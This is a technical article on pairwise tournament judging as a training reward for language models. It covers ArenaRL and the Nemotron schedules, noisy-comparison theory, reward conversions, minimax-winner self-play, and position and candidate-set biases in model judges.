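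The best argument for a format that needs fewer matches per output may be that it allows larger groups. A seeded knockout of sixteen takes 30 matches and a round robin of eight takes 28, yet the policies trained with them had win rates of 41.8% and 32.9%, respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because sixteen outputs also take twice as long to generate and give the policy twice as much to learn from in each group. For agents that make many tool calls, generating the outputs can be a large part of the total cost.

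### ArenaRL against individual scores

The main experiment compared the tournament with GRPO and GSPO, which both base rewards on individual scores. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits the change in the whole output's probability rather than each token's. The writing column in the table below shows the average score on three writing benchmarks, out of 100.

| Training | Travel win rate (%) | Research win rate (%) | Valid research answers (%) | Writing score |
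|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.2 |
| GRPO, individual scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.6 |
| GSPO, individual scores | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.3 |

On the travel tasks, GRPO with individual scores did no better than imitation alone, while the tournament raised the win rate by 25 points. The tournament beat both baselines even with two outputs per group, where it is little more than one comparison with the anchor.

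The research win rates need more careful reading because they cover only valid answers. Many agents filled their context window, the maximum text a model can process, before they produced an answer. Out of 100 test queries, GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 answers and ArenaRL's 64.3% on 99. If missing answers counted as losses, the rates would be about 4% and 64%. Much of the tournament's advantage here comes from its agent learning to finish, which is valuable but different from the benefit emphasised in the argument for comparisons, finer distinctions between good reports.

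On both sets of agent tasks, the tournament's judge also had the advantage of seeing more than the final answer. Writing is a cleaner test in this respect because it involves no tool calls. ArenaRL's lead over GRPO there was smaller but still substantial, at 6.7 points, and it beat the better of the two baselines in all ten categories except question answering.

Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges, so the policy may have learned that model's particular preferences. The model judges agreed with human evaluators in 73.9% of cases, which makes it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact. Outside the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that the company's main metric rose from 69% to 80% on complex planning requests from Amap, but they give no comparison with training on individual scores.

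### NVIDIA's changing schedules

NVIDIA used three tournament formats for its Nemotron language models within a year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a circular schedule, in which each response is compared with the next one and the last with the first. Each training step covers 128 prompts with 16 responses each, so this schedule takes 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. A round robin, which compares every pair, would take 120 per prompt, or 15,360 per step, which the report calls prohibitively expensive.

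The judge is a large model that NVIDIA trained to compare two responses. It reasons about both, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking score that breaks ties. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two matches. Using scores instead of just wins mostly eliminates the five-way tie for first place that a ring would otherwise produce. Each response also appears once in first position and once in second. If the judge adds a constant bonus to whichever response comes first, every response gets that bonus once, and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

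The ring still connects all responses in one graph of comparisons, so a program could in principle use chains of matches to infer how responses that never met compare. But the reward is only the average of a response's scores from its own two matches, so results elsewhere in the ring don't affect it.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs, again with 16 responses per prompt and the same way of combining scores. The only stated reason is to ensure high-quality training signals. This stage lasted about 30 steps, so the full schedule came to roughly 460,000 comparisons, while a ring would have needed about 61,000. A round robin is more practical in a short run. The report doesn't compare the two schedules, so we know that NVIDIA's researchers preferred the round robin but not how much the extra comparisons helped.

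In the latest change, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces the ring with a fixed opponent from outside the group, a response by the open model Gemma 4 31B-it. This takes as many matches as a ring, but every response to a prompt is compared with the same opponent. NVIDIA also trained the judge to reason more briefly, which made training substantially faster. A tournament's total compute is the number of matches times the compute per match, and the second factor can be just as easy to reduce.

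### What the theory of noisy comparisons says

In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied how many comparisons a program needs when each has a constant, independent probability of being wrong and can be repeated. With a failure probability of at most Q, finding the best of N items takes on the order of N log(1/Q) comparisons, while sorting all of them takes on the order of N log(N/Q). For a given Q, the number of comparisons per item therefore grows with the size of the group for a full ranking, but not for finding the winner.

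Feige and colleagues proposed a knockout format, which they compare to the NBA championship, where pairs play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Because few teams are left for the long series, the total stays below 3N games for N teams. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) shows that repeating every match often enough to be nearly sure of the winner takes more games than necessary, because each result has to be more certain as the number of matches grows.

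Suppose a judge picks the better of two outputs 80% of the time. In a knockout of eight outputs with one comparison per match, the best output wins all three of its matches 51% of the time (0.8³). If the rounds are instead best of one, three and five, it wins 68% of the time, but the tournament takes 15 comparisons instead of 7. With sixteen outputs, the best output wins 41% of the time with one comparison per match, and 65% of the time with the longer rounds plus a best-of-seven final, which takes 37 comparisons.

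 *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) puts the cost of a full ranking in terms of information. A comparison with error probability p provides at most 1 − h(p) bits, where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the judge is wrong one time in five, each match gives at most 0.28 bits of information. Eight outputs have 40,320 possible orders, and identifying the right one takes 15.3 bits, so a nearly certain ranking needs at least 55 matches, about twice as many as a round robin. Identifying only the best of eight takes 3 bits, or at least 11 matches. For sixteen outputs, the minimum is 160 matches for the ranking and 15 for the winner. Real methods need more matches than these minimums.

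The number of comparisons needed also depends on whether a schedule can react to results. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a program has to fix the whole list of matches in advance, even finding the best of N items takes on the order of N² comparisons. Even with a perfect judge, the best and second-best outputs may both beat everything else, so only a direct match can tell them apart. Any two outputs could be the top two, so a fixed list that guarantees the right winner has to include every pair. A ring or a single anchor therefore can't guarantee the right winner from wins alone, but a knockout can, because it chooses later matches based on earlier results.

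A tournament that chooses its comparisons based on earlier results has to wait for those results, but it can work well with only a few rounds. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) proves that a constant number of rounds is enough to find the best of N items with only slightly more than order N comparisons.

Language-model judges break the assumptions behind these results in two ways. Repeating a comparison helps only if the errors are independent, and a judge that prefers the longer of two reports will probably prefer it again. Judges also err more often on close pairs than on clear ones. This makes the best output harder to find, but missing it matters less, because the output that wins by mistake is usually almost as good. Judges that give scores as well as winners, like those in *ArenaRL* and *Nemotron 3 Nano*, also provide information that the theory doesn't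 account for.

### Why training needs more of the ranking

In a knockout, the second-best output goes out in the first round if it is drawn against the best. This doesn't matter for selection, because the user still gets the best output, but it distorts the reward in training. If the reward is the number of rounds an output survives in a plain knockout of eight, four outputs get 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and the champion gets 3. A first-round loser has an advantage of −0.83. With a random draw, the two best outputs meet in the first round one time in seven, and when they do, the policy learns to avoid the second-best output as strongly as the worst.

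Seeding makes this less likely, and the extra matches in a Swiss tournament or double elimination reduce its effect. All of these use matches on outputs that have no chance of winning. Those matches would be wasted if the goal were only to select the best output, but they are useful in training because the order of the losers also affects the update.

Training, however, can tolerate a good deal of luck in the draw. In a ring with a random order, an output meets two random rivals, so its expected share of wins is the same as its win rate in a round robin, but the result is much noisier. With a perfect judge, an output in the middle of a group of sixteen would have a win rate near 0.5 in every round robin, while in a ring its share of wins would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.34. A training step averages over many prompts, which cancels part of this noise, and the compute saved by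 running fewer matches can go to more prompts. A user who receives one selected report gets no such averaging, because the choice depends on a single tournament.

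## How match results become a training reward

A tournament produces a list of results, such as "A beat B", but GRPO needs one number for each output. The four common conversions are the win rate, the rank scaled to between 0 and 1, points accumulated over rounds, and strengths fitted with the Bradley-Terry model. They mostly agree when the results form a clean ranking, so their differences are easiest to see in a group whose results don't.

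Among four drafts of the same report, A might beat the other three, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B in a cycle. A careful judge can produce such results if it prefers whichever draft is better on at least two of three criteria. For example, the three weaker drafts might rank, from best to worst, B, C, D on coverage, C, D, B on evidence, and D, B, C on clarity. Then B beats C on coverage and clarity, C beats D on coverage and evidence, and D beats B on evidence and clarity. Chang and colleagues show a real cycle of this kind among images that one generator made for a single prompt.

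### Win rates

In a round robin of N outputs, the win rate of output i is

wᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σⱼ oᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over its rivals, and oᵢⱼ is 1 if i beats j, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the example, A has a win rate of 1 and the others have 1/3 each. The mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so A gets an advantage of +1.73 and B, C and D get −0.58 each. (The Copeland score that Chang and colleagues use gives the same advantages, because it is just the win rate multiplied by N − 1.)

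The three drafts in the cycle get equal win rates, which seems right, since nothing in the results separates them. But win rates also depend on the rest of the group. If a fifth draft joins and loses every match, each of the others gains one win. Chang and colleagues point out that this preserves the order and relative spacing of the original rewards. However, the mean and standard deviation change if they include the fifth draft. The win rates are then 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the advantages of B, C and D rise from −0.58 to 0, although those drafts haven't changed.

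### Ranks and points

The evenly spaced rewards in *ArenaRL* follow the formula

rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ / (N − 1)

where the best output has rank 0. If a round robin has no ties or cycles, this is exactly the win rate, because the output at rank 0 has won all its matches, the next has lost one, and so on. The conversions differ in our example, where a program has to let B, C and D share a rank or find some way to order them.

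A knockout does order them, but the order comes from the draw. Four drafts can meet in three different brackets:

| First round | Final | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats D | A beats C | C |
| A beats C, D beats B | A beats D | D |
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | B |

A wins every time, so a knockout is reliable here for selecting one draft. Second place goes to the draft that avoids both A and the other draft that beats it in the first round. If the first-round losers share the last two ranks, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the advantages are +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The draw therefore determines which of the three evenly matched drafts the policy learns to imitate and which two it learns to avoid. Each of the three gets an average reward of 1/3 across the three brackets, the same as its win rate, but a training step uses only one bracket.

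Yang and colleagues reduce this luck by repeating the tournament with a new draw. In their method, a draft earns one point for each round it wins, and its points sᵢ add up over all the repeats. The tournament reward is

rᵢ = (sᵢ − min s) / (max s − min s)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. In one bracket of our example, A earns two points, the runner-up one and the others none. Three repeats that happen to use all three brackets give A six points and the others one each, which leads to the same advantages as the round robin. But three random draws are all different only 22% of the time. If C reaches the final twice and D once, the advantages are +1.65 for A, −0.11 for C, −0.55 for D and −0.99 for B, so some of the luck remains. Three knockouts of four drafts also take nine matches, when a round robin takes six. Repeating knockouts saves matches only in larger groups.

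Rescaling the points to run from 0 to 1 matters because Yang and colleagues add a point for correct formatting before they compute advantages. Without the formatting point, rescaling would have no effect, since the advantage formula removes the scale. A draft can earn up to 24 tournament points in eight repeats with eight drafts, so one point for formatting would hardly count if the points weren't rescaled. After rescaling, the gap between the best and worst tournament results equals the formatting point.

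### Strengths fitted to an incomplete schedule

Win rates are comparable only if the outputs have faced equally strong opponents, which schedules with fewer matches than a round robin don't guarantee. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each newly finished output with the best, median and worst of the earlier ones, so an output's record depends partly on which opponents it faced.

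To separate an output's quality from its schedule, they use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a strength β and assumes that output i beats output j with probability

Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

This is the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used to fit a reward function to human choices. Here, though, a program fits one strength per output to the matches within a single group, and discards the strengths after the update. Zhou and colleagues find the strengths that minimise

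L = −2 Σ [oᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − oᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)] + ½ Σ βᵢ²

where the first sum runs over the matches played. The factor of 2 is there because they count each match from both sides. The last term pulls all strengths towards zero. Without it, an undefeated output would have infinite strength, because raising its strength would always improve the fit. They then rescale the strengths to run from 0 to 1.

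Suppose the four drafts play only the ring A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A. The missing matches are A against C and B against D.

| Draft | Results | Win rate | Fitted strength | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beat B and D | 1 | +0.92 | +1.41 | +1.39 |
| B | beat C, lost to A | 1/2 | +0.18 | 0 | +0.27 |
| C | beat D, lost to B | 1/2 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.27 |
| D | lost to C and A | 0 | −0.92 | −1.41 | −1.39 |

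B and C have the same win rate, but B faced A, the strongest draft, while C faced D, which lost both its matches. The fit adjusts the strengths until each draft's expected number of wins against the opponents it met is close to its actual number, with the remaining difference due to the pull towards zero. If B and C had equal strengths, B's expected number of wins would be lower because its opponents were harder, but both won once, so the fit gives B a higher strength.

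This correction depends on the assumption that one number can describe each draft's strength. The fitted model gives B a 75% chance of beating D, but in the full round robin D beats B. No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, because B would have to be stronger than C, C stronger than D, and D stronger than B. When fitted to the full round robin, the model gives the three drafts equal strengths and the same advantages as the win rates, so it helps only when the schedule is incomplete. It then fills in the missing results by assuming there are no cycles.

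*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents cycles by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single strength. In the simplest version, response i is a point (xᵢ, yᵢ), and xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ gives the log-odds that it beats response j. Three points spaced evenly around a circle centered on the origin then form a cycle in which each is favored to beat the next. If all the points have the same y, the formula depends only on the difference in x, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The paper's model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing. It could improve predictions of missing matches, but GRPO would still need those predictions reduced to one number per output, such as an expected win rate.

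### Why coin tosses give full-sized advantages

All four conversions feed into the same advantage formula. When the rewards in a group differ, dividing by their standard deviation makes the average squared advantage exactly 1, so every such group gets advantages of the same overall size, regardless of how its results came about.

Suppose the four drafts are identical and the judge decides each of the six matches by tossing a coin. There are 64 possible sets of results, which fall into four patterns:

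| Wins of the four drafts | Share of groups | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 37.5% | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 37.5% | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12.5% | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 12.5% | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

An accurate judge also produces the first row for four drafts of clearly different quality. No row has advantages of zero, because six wins can't be shared equally among four drafts. Equal shares are impossible for any even number of outputs if the judge never declares a tie. A judge that scored identical drafts separately could give them equal scores and leave the policy unchanged, but such a tournament always changes the policy.

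Random errors in the updates partly cancel over many prompts, but they make training less efficient. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's update under GRPO's normalisation. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, the bound is inversely proportional to the rewards' variance, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

A simple response is to skip dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the main difference between three training methods. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. The DAPO rule would never discard our coin-toss groups. The Dr. GRPO rule would help, because coin tosses produce less spread-out win rates than real differences do. For N outputs, the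 average variance of coin-toss win rates is 3/(N + 1) times that of a perfect ranking. Without the division, typical advantages in a coin-toss group would therefore be about 58% as large as those in a clearly ranked group when each group has eight outputs, and about 42% as large when each has sixteen.

This works for win rates but not for ranks. A ranking of eight outputs always gives the rewards 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, whether the judge was certain or guessing, so the advantage formula receives no information about how decisive the tournament was.

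*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers on a non-verifiable task with rewards from a learned scorer. When rewards were sparse and free of noise, omitting it made little difference. The experiment with the learned scorer used individual scores, so it supports the general argument about noise but doesn't show how much a tournament would gain from omitting the division.

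### Ties and graded margins

If the judge declared a tie in every match between identical drafts, they would all have a win rate of 1/2 and cause no update. But if A beats B and the other five matches are ties, the win rates are 2/3, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, and the advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. A single doubtful verdict then gives A a larger advantage than the winner of a clear ranking gets. Without the division by the standard deviation, A's advantage would be only a third of that winner's. Tripathi and colleagues also found that judges seldom declare ties.

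How a program counts ties also affects the reward. The round-robin formula in *ArenaRL* gives an output credit only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss for both sides. Two excellent outputs that tie therefore get no credit for the match, whereas the usual rule would give each half a point.

Graded margins measure how strongly the judge prefers the winner. Chang and colleagues calculate them from the log-odds of the judge's answer, not just the answer. They show the judge each pair of images in both orders and add one image's log-odds from the two orders, which cancels any constant preference for the first position. If the judge gives an image a 90% chance in one order and a 40% chance in the other, the log-odds are about +2.2 and −0.4, and the image wins with a margin of +1.8. Counting only the two votes would give a tie. For the training reward, though, they keep only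 the sign of the margin, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

A program could instead use the judge's probability in place of oᵢⱼ. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of winning each of its matches, and the winner of every other match only 55%. A small change in the judge's probability could then reverse the match between B and D.

| Reward | Advantages of A, B, C, D if D beats B | Advantages if B beats D |
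|---|---|---|
| Win rate | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Average probability | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.72, −0.43, −0.57, −0.72 |

With win rates, one reversed verdict changes B's advantage from negative to positive and more than doubles the penalty for D, while the advantages computed from probabilities barely move. Probabilities give this protection only if the group also contains clear differences. If every match is 51 to 49, the probabilities are just the wins and losses scaled down, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the scaling. For the same reason, the advantages from a round robin don't change under a setting Zhou and colleagues describe, which replaces 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.9 and 0.1, for all matches. The setting can only matter when they fit strengths.

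Graded margins are also useful only if the judge's confidence is informative. A judge that assigns 99% confidence to every verdict produces almost the same rewards as one that only picks winners.

### What win-rate training aims at

The advantages determine a single update. Over many updates, the opposition changes along with the policy, so it isn't obvious where training on win rates leads. The best theoretical answer comes from Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They define the preference between two outputs x and y as

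P(x, y) = 2 · Pr(x beats y) − 1

which is 1 if x always wins, 0 if the two are even and −1 if x always loses. Swapping the outputs reverses the sign. The reward for an output is its average preference over outputs from the current policy:

r(x) = E[P(x, y)], with y sampled from the current policy

For tasks with prompts, the algorithm samples several outputs per prompt and compares each with the others in a round robin. The reward is the output's win rate, w, rescaled to 2w − 1. An output's win rate against seven other outputs from the same policy is an unbiased but noisy estimate of its win rate against the policy as a whole. The theory therefore applies to round-robin win rates, but not directly to knockout ranks or fitted strengths.

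The target is a minimax winner, an idea from social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many people. A minimax winner is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

max over p of min over q of P(p, q)

where P(p, q) is the average preference for outputs of policy p over outputs of policy q. No policy can have a worst case above zero, since it only breaks even against itself. Swamy and colleagues show that a minimax winner always exists, and its worst case is exactly zero. In other words, no other policy beats it more than half the time.

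If one output beats all the others, the minimax winner always produces it. In our example, draft A beats the other three, so the policy should learn to write drafts like A, as it would if trained on any score that ranks A first. The cycle among B, C and D makes no difference. Without A, a policy that always wrote B would lose every match to one that always wrote D, and always writing C or D would likewise lose to one of the other drafts. Only a policy that writes B, C and D a third of the time each would break even against every other policy.

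The shares need not be equal. In an example by Swamy and colleagues, option a beats b 70% of the time, b always beats c, and c always beats a. The minimax winner chooses a and b five times in twelve each and c twice in twelve. Training on a single score can't produce this mixture. A reward model fitted to these preferences scores b highest because b has the highest average win rate. But a policy that always chooses b loses 70% of the time to one that always chooses a. Even with a penalty for moving away from an initial policy that chooses all three equally often, the trained policy chooses a and c equally often, not in the minimax winner's ratio of five to two.

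The value of a mixture depends on what causes the cycle. If groups of users disagree, a mixture gives each group something it prefers. If the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes, there is less reason to prefer the mixture to any one of the outputs. The theory also doesn't guarantee variety when there is no cycle. If half the users prefer each of two options, a policy that always chooses the same one still wins half its comparisons on average against any other policy, so it is a minimax winner too, even though Swamy and colleagues worry about reward models that lead to such a policy.

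### Why one policy is enough

A minimax winner is the solution to a game between two policies, and the standard way to find it is to train two policies against each other. This takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself is enough. Swapping the players only reverses the sign of the preference, so two policies that start out the same and learn by the same rule get the same rewards, make the same updates, and remain identical in every round.

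The convergence theorem uses the concept of regret. This is the difference between the total reward the best fixed policy would have collected over T rounds and the total the learner actually collected. A learning rule is no-regret if the average per round, Reg(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows. The argument then takes four steps:

1. In each round, the policy's expected reward against itself is zero, because every win for one of its outputs is a loss for another.
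2. The regret is therefore simply the total reward that the best fixed rival would have collected against the T successive policies.
3. Preferences average linearly, so this total is T times the rival's reward against the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random for each output.
4. No rival can therefore have an edge of more than Reg(T)/T over the average policy, and this bound shrinks to zero.

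The bound is 2Reg(T)/T because it adds the possible gains of both players. For the idealised version of the algorithm, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If one policy beats every other by a clear margin, and the others beat each other by no more than that margin, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes only about twice as many rounds. Being able to handle cycles therefore doesn't slow training much when there is a clear best policy.

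The four drafts show both cases. If the policy starts by producing each equally often, A gets a reward of +3/4 and the others get −1/4. A becomes more common, and its reward falls towards zero because more of its matches are against other copies of A. If A is removed and the policy writes B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, D gets +1/4, B gets 0 and C gets −1/4, so D becomes more common. Once D is more common than B, C's share grows, which in turn raises B's reward. The policy can keep cycling through the three drafts while its average over time gets closer to equal shares.

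Swamy and colleagues saw this behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. Their preference rule divided the plane into wedge-shaped slices, and a run lost if it ended in the slice just behind its rival's. If both runs ended in the same slice, the one further from the centre won. During training, the robot's final position kept moving around a full circle. The average over training solved the task, although no single stage did. In a simpler test with three options and three groups of raters, the algorithm found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option.

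In simulated control tasks without preference cycles, win rates matched or beat a reward model updated continuously during training when preferences followed a true reward. When some preferences were reversed at random, the win-rate method did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but clearly worse on others. A fitted reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, while a win rate uses only the current few.

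### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem applies to the average of all the policies in a training run, but developers normally deploy the last policy or the best checkpoint. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm also returns a single policy, the one that performs best on validation data. When one output is clearly best, the difference hardly matters, because the later policies and the average both concentrate on that output. When the best outputs form a cycle, the last policy may strongly favour one of them and lose to a rival that the average policy would draw with. With some learning rules the last policy does converge, but ordinary GRPO has no such guarantee.

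The theorem also requires a no-regret learning rule that can choose any mixture of policies. Training a neural network with PPO or GRPO only approximates this. The basic theorem also assumes that the learner knows its exact expected reward. For a finite set of policies, Swamy and colleagues extend the theorem to a learner that sees the result of only one comparison per round, but this extension requires a more restricted learning rule.

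GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another departure from the theory. In the theory, rewards become more equal as the policy approaches a minimax winner, since none of its outputs has an edge over the policy as a whole, and so the updates shrink. In GRPO, the win rates of a small group still differ by chance, and the division rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small they were. The policy therefore keeps getting large, mostly random updates near the minimax winner.

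The theorem also assumes one fixed preference function that depends only on the prompt and the two outputs. A judge whose verdict depends on which output comes first breaks this assumption unless the program averages over both orders. Even with a consistent judge, the minimax winner is only the best policy by that judge's preferences. Like the win rates, it doesn't reflect how much better one output is than another, so in Yu's example it always chooses the option that usually wins but occasionally fails badly.

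Later work has brought self-play to language models, which Swamy and colleagues did not test. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, train the policy so that each response's log-probability changes by

η · (win rate − ½)

where η sets the size of the step. With our four drafts, A's log-probability should rise by η/2 and the others' should fall by η/6. There is no division by the standard deviation, so a group with win rates close to ½ causes only a small change. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters, they raised the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. The benchmark adjusts for the length of answers.

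In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play of this kind can drift into responses that the judge can't assess reliably. They add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, similar to the one in GRPO. Under their assumptions, the last policy, not just the average policy, converges to the solution of the penalized game. On the same benchmark, the penalty raised the win rate from 28.5% to 35.4% for the Mistral model and from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A smaller Gemma model gained only 1.3 points.

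## Consistency of the judge: order, rival outputs and cycles

Every conversion from match results to rewards inherits the judge's mistakes. Some of those mistakes show up as inconsistencies, which a program can detect without knowing which output is really better. Tournaments have to deal with three kinds:

- Order bias: the judge picks draft A when A comes first in the message, and draft B when B comes first.
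- Candidate-set sensitivity: the judge prefers A to B when it reads A, B and C together, but prefers B to A once a poor draft D joins them.
- Cycles: the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders reduces order bias, and never showing it more than two outputs at a time prevents other candidates from affecting the comparison. Even with both precautions, the judge's preferences can form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

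### Order bias

Chang and colleagues measured how order bias distorts a reward. In one of their training setups, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B compared every pair in a group of eight images once, with the lower-numbered image always shown first. The first-shown image won 62.5% of about 717,000 matches. Because image 1 was always shown first and image 8 always second, the mean reward fell from 0.625 for image 1 to 0.376 for image 8.

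The numbers only record the order in which the policy sampled the images, so the averages should have been equal. In a clearly ranked group of eight, win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the bias gives the first image an average advantage of roughly +0.38 and the last roughly −0.38. The policy can't learn to exploit this bias, because an image's number is unrelated to its content, but the bias adds a lot of noise to each update.

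The same paper reports how often five judges picked the image that annotators preferred in 729 pairs from the MJ-Bench benchmark. The last column uses the sum of each judge's log-odds from both orders of the pair.

| Judge | Better image first (%) | Better image second (%) | Random order (%) | Both orders, summed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6 | 45.1 | 65.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
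| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4 | 43.3 | 64.8 | 70.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2 | 49.7 | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 64.5 |

Judges of text are also sensitive to order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 newspaper articles, and showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. They kept summaries of the same article to about the same length, because the judges otherwise picked the longer one 74% of the time. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Since a reversed verdict is wrong in one of the two orders, a judge that reverses 53% of its verdicts can be right at most 73.5% of the time if it sees each pair once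 in a random order.

The direction of position bias can change even for a single judge. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had GPT-5-mini compare solutions to problems from a mathematics competition. It picked the first solution 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, but 68% when the weaker Qwen3-8B had. A single measurement of a judge's bias therefore can't be used to correct all of its comparisons.

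The judge's confidence predicts well which verdicts will flip when the outputs are swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that compares pairs of statements, on replications of political science studies. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where the model's confidence was lowest, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where it was above 95%. Similarity between the outputs predicts flips much less well. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the pairs on which the judges flipped were hardly more alike, in wording or structure, than the pairs they ranked consistently.

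### Random order, two votes or summed log-odds

The remedy that needs the least computation is to choose at random which output comes first. This removes any systematic advantage for low-numbered outputs and adds no messages, but the bias still affects every verdict.

Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and the benefit depends on how the program combines the two answers. Adding the log-odds cancels the position bias if the bias is equally strong in both orders, as with the graded margins described earlier. Counting votes ignores the strength of each answer, so the match is a tie unless the judge's preference is stronger than its bias.

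Such ties are common. Among the three best images for each prompt in Chang and colleagues' main dataset, the two votes conflicted on 45% of pairs with Qwen3-VL-8B and on 29% with the 32-billion-parameter version.

Summing requires the probabilities behind the judge's answer, which many commercial models don't provide. A judge that only writes text can still score both outputs in each order, and a program can then add up the scores, as in *ArenaRL*. Guan and Du instead settled conflicting votes with a coin toss, which avoids ties but discards the same information.

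Changing what the judge is asked can also make it more consistent. Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it reflect on them before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. However, they count two "equal" verdicts as agreement, so a judge can become more consistent just by calling more pairs equal, which gives a training run less to learn from.

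### When a third output changes the verdict

Listwise judging uses much less compute than a round robin, but the judge's choice between two outputs can depend on what else is in the message. Chang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-VL-32B was given three images for a prompt and confidently picked A. When they added D, an image made for a different prompt, the judge picked B instead, even though it had rated D at 1.1 out of 10 when shown D alone, and D had lost to both A and B in pairwise comparisons.

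To measure how easily this happens, they took 300 prompts from HPDv2, a dataset in which people ranked nine images per prompt. They showed the judge the three images people ranked highest, plus a fourth that the judge considered worse. The fourth image had to score at least one point below both A and B when the judge rated it alone, and lose to both in either order. They tried up to fifty such images per prompt, one at a time, and checked whether the judge's pick stayed the same.

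When the best images are nearly tied, a trivial change can alter which one wins. The control test therefore used fifty near-identical copies of one worse image, with tiny changes in compression, brightness and position. The excess in the next table is the difference between the two tests, in percentage points.

| Judge | Pick varied with fifty worse images (%) | Pick varied with fifty copies (%) | Excess | Excess when judging pairs |
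|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 |

Fifty tries are effectively a search for an image that causes trouble, so the excess does not measure how often one listwise message goes wrong. Adding a single worse image changed the original pick for 19 to 27% of prompts, depending on the judge. Adding a copy of another worse image did so about as often, and adding a plain grey square only slightly less often. Almost anything extra in the message disturbs a close decision. When the three original images were further apart in quality (first, fifth and ninth in the human ranking), the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points.

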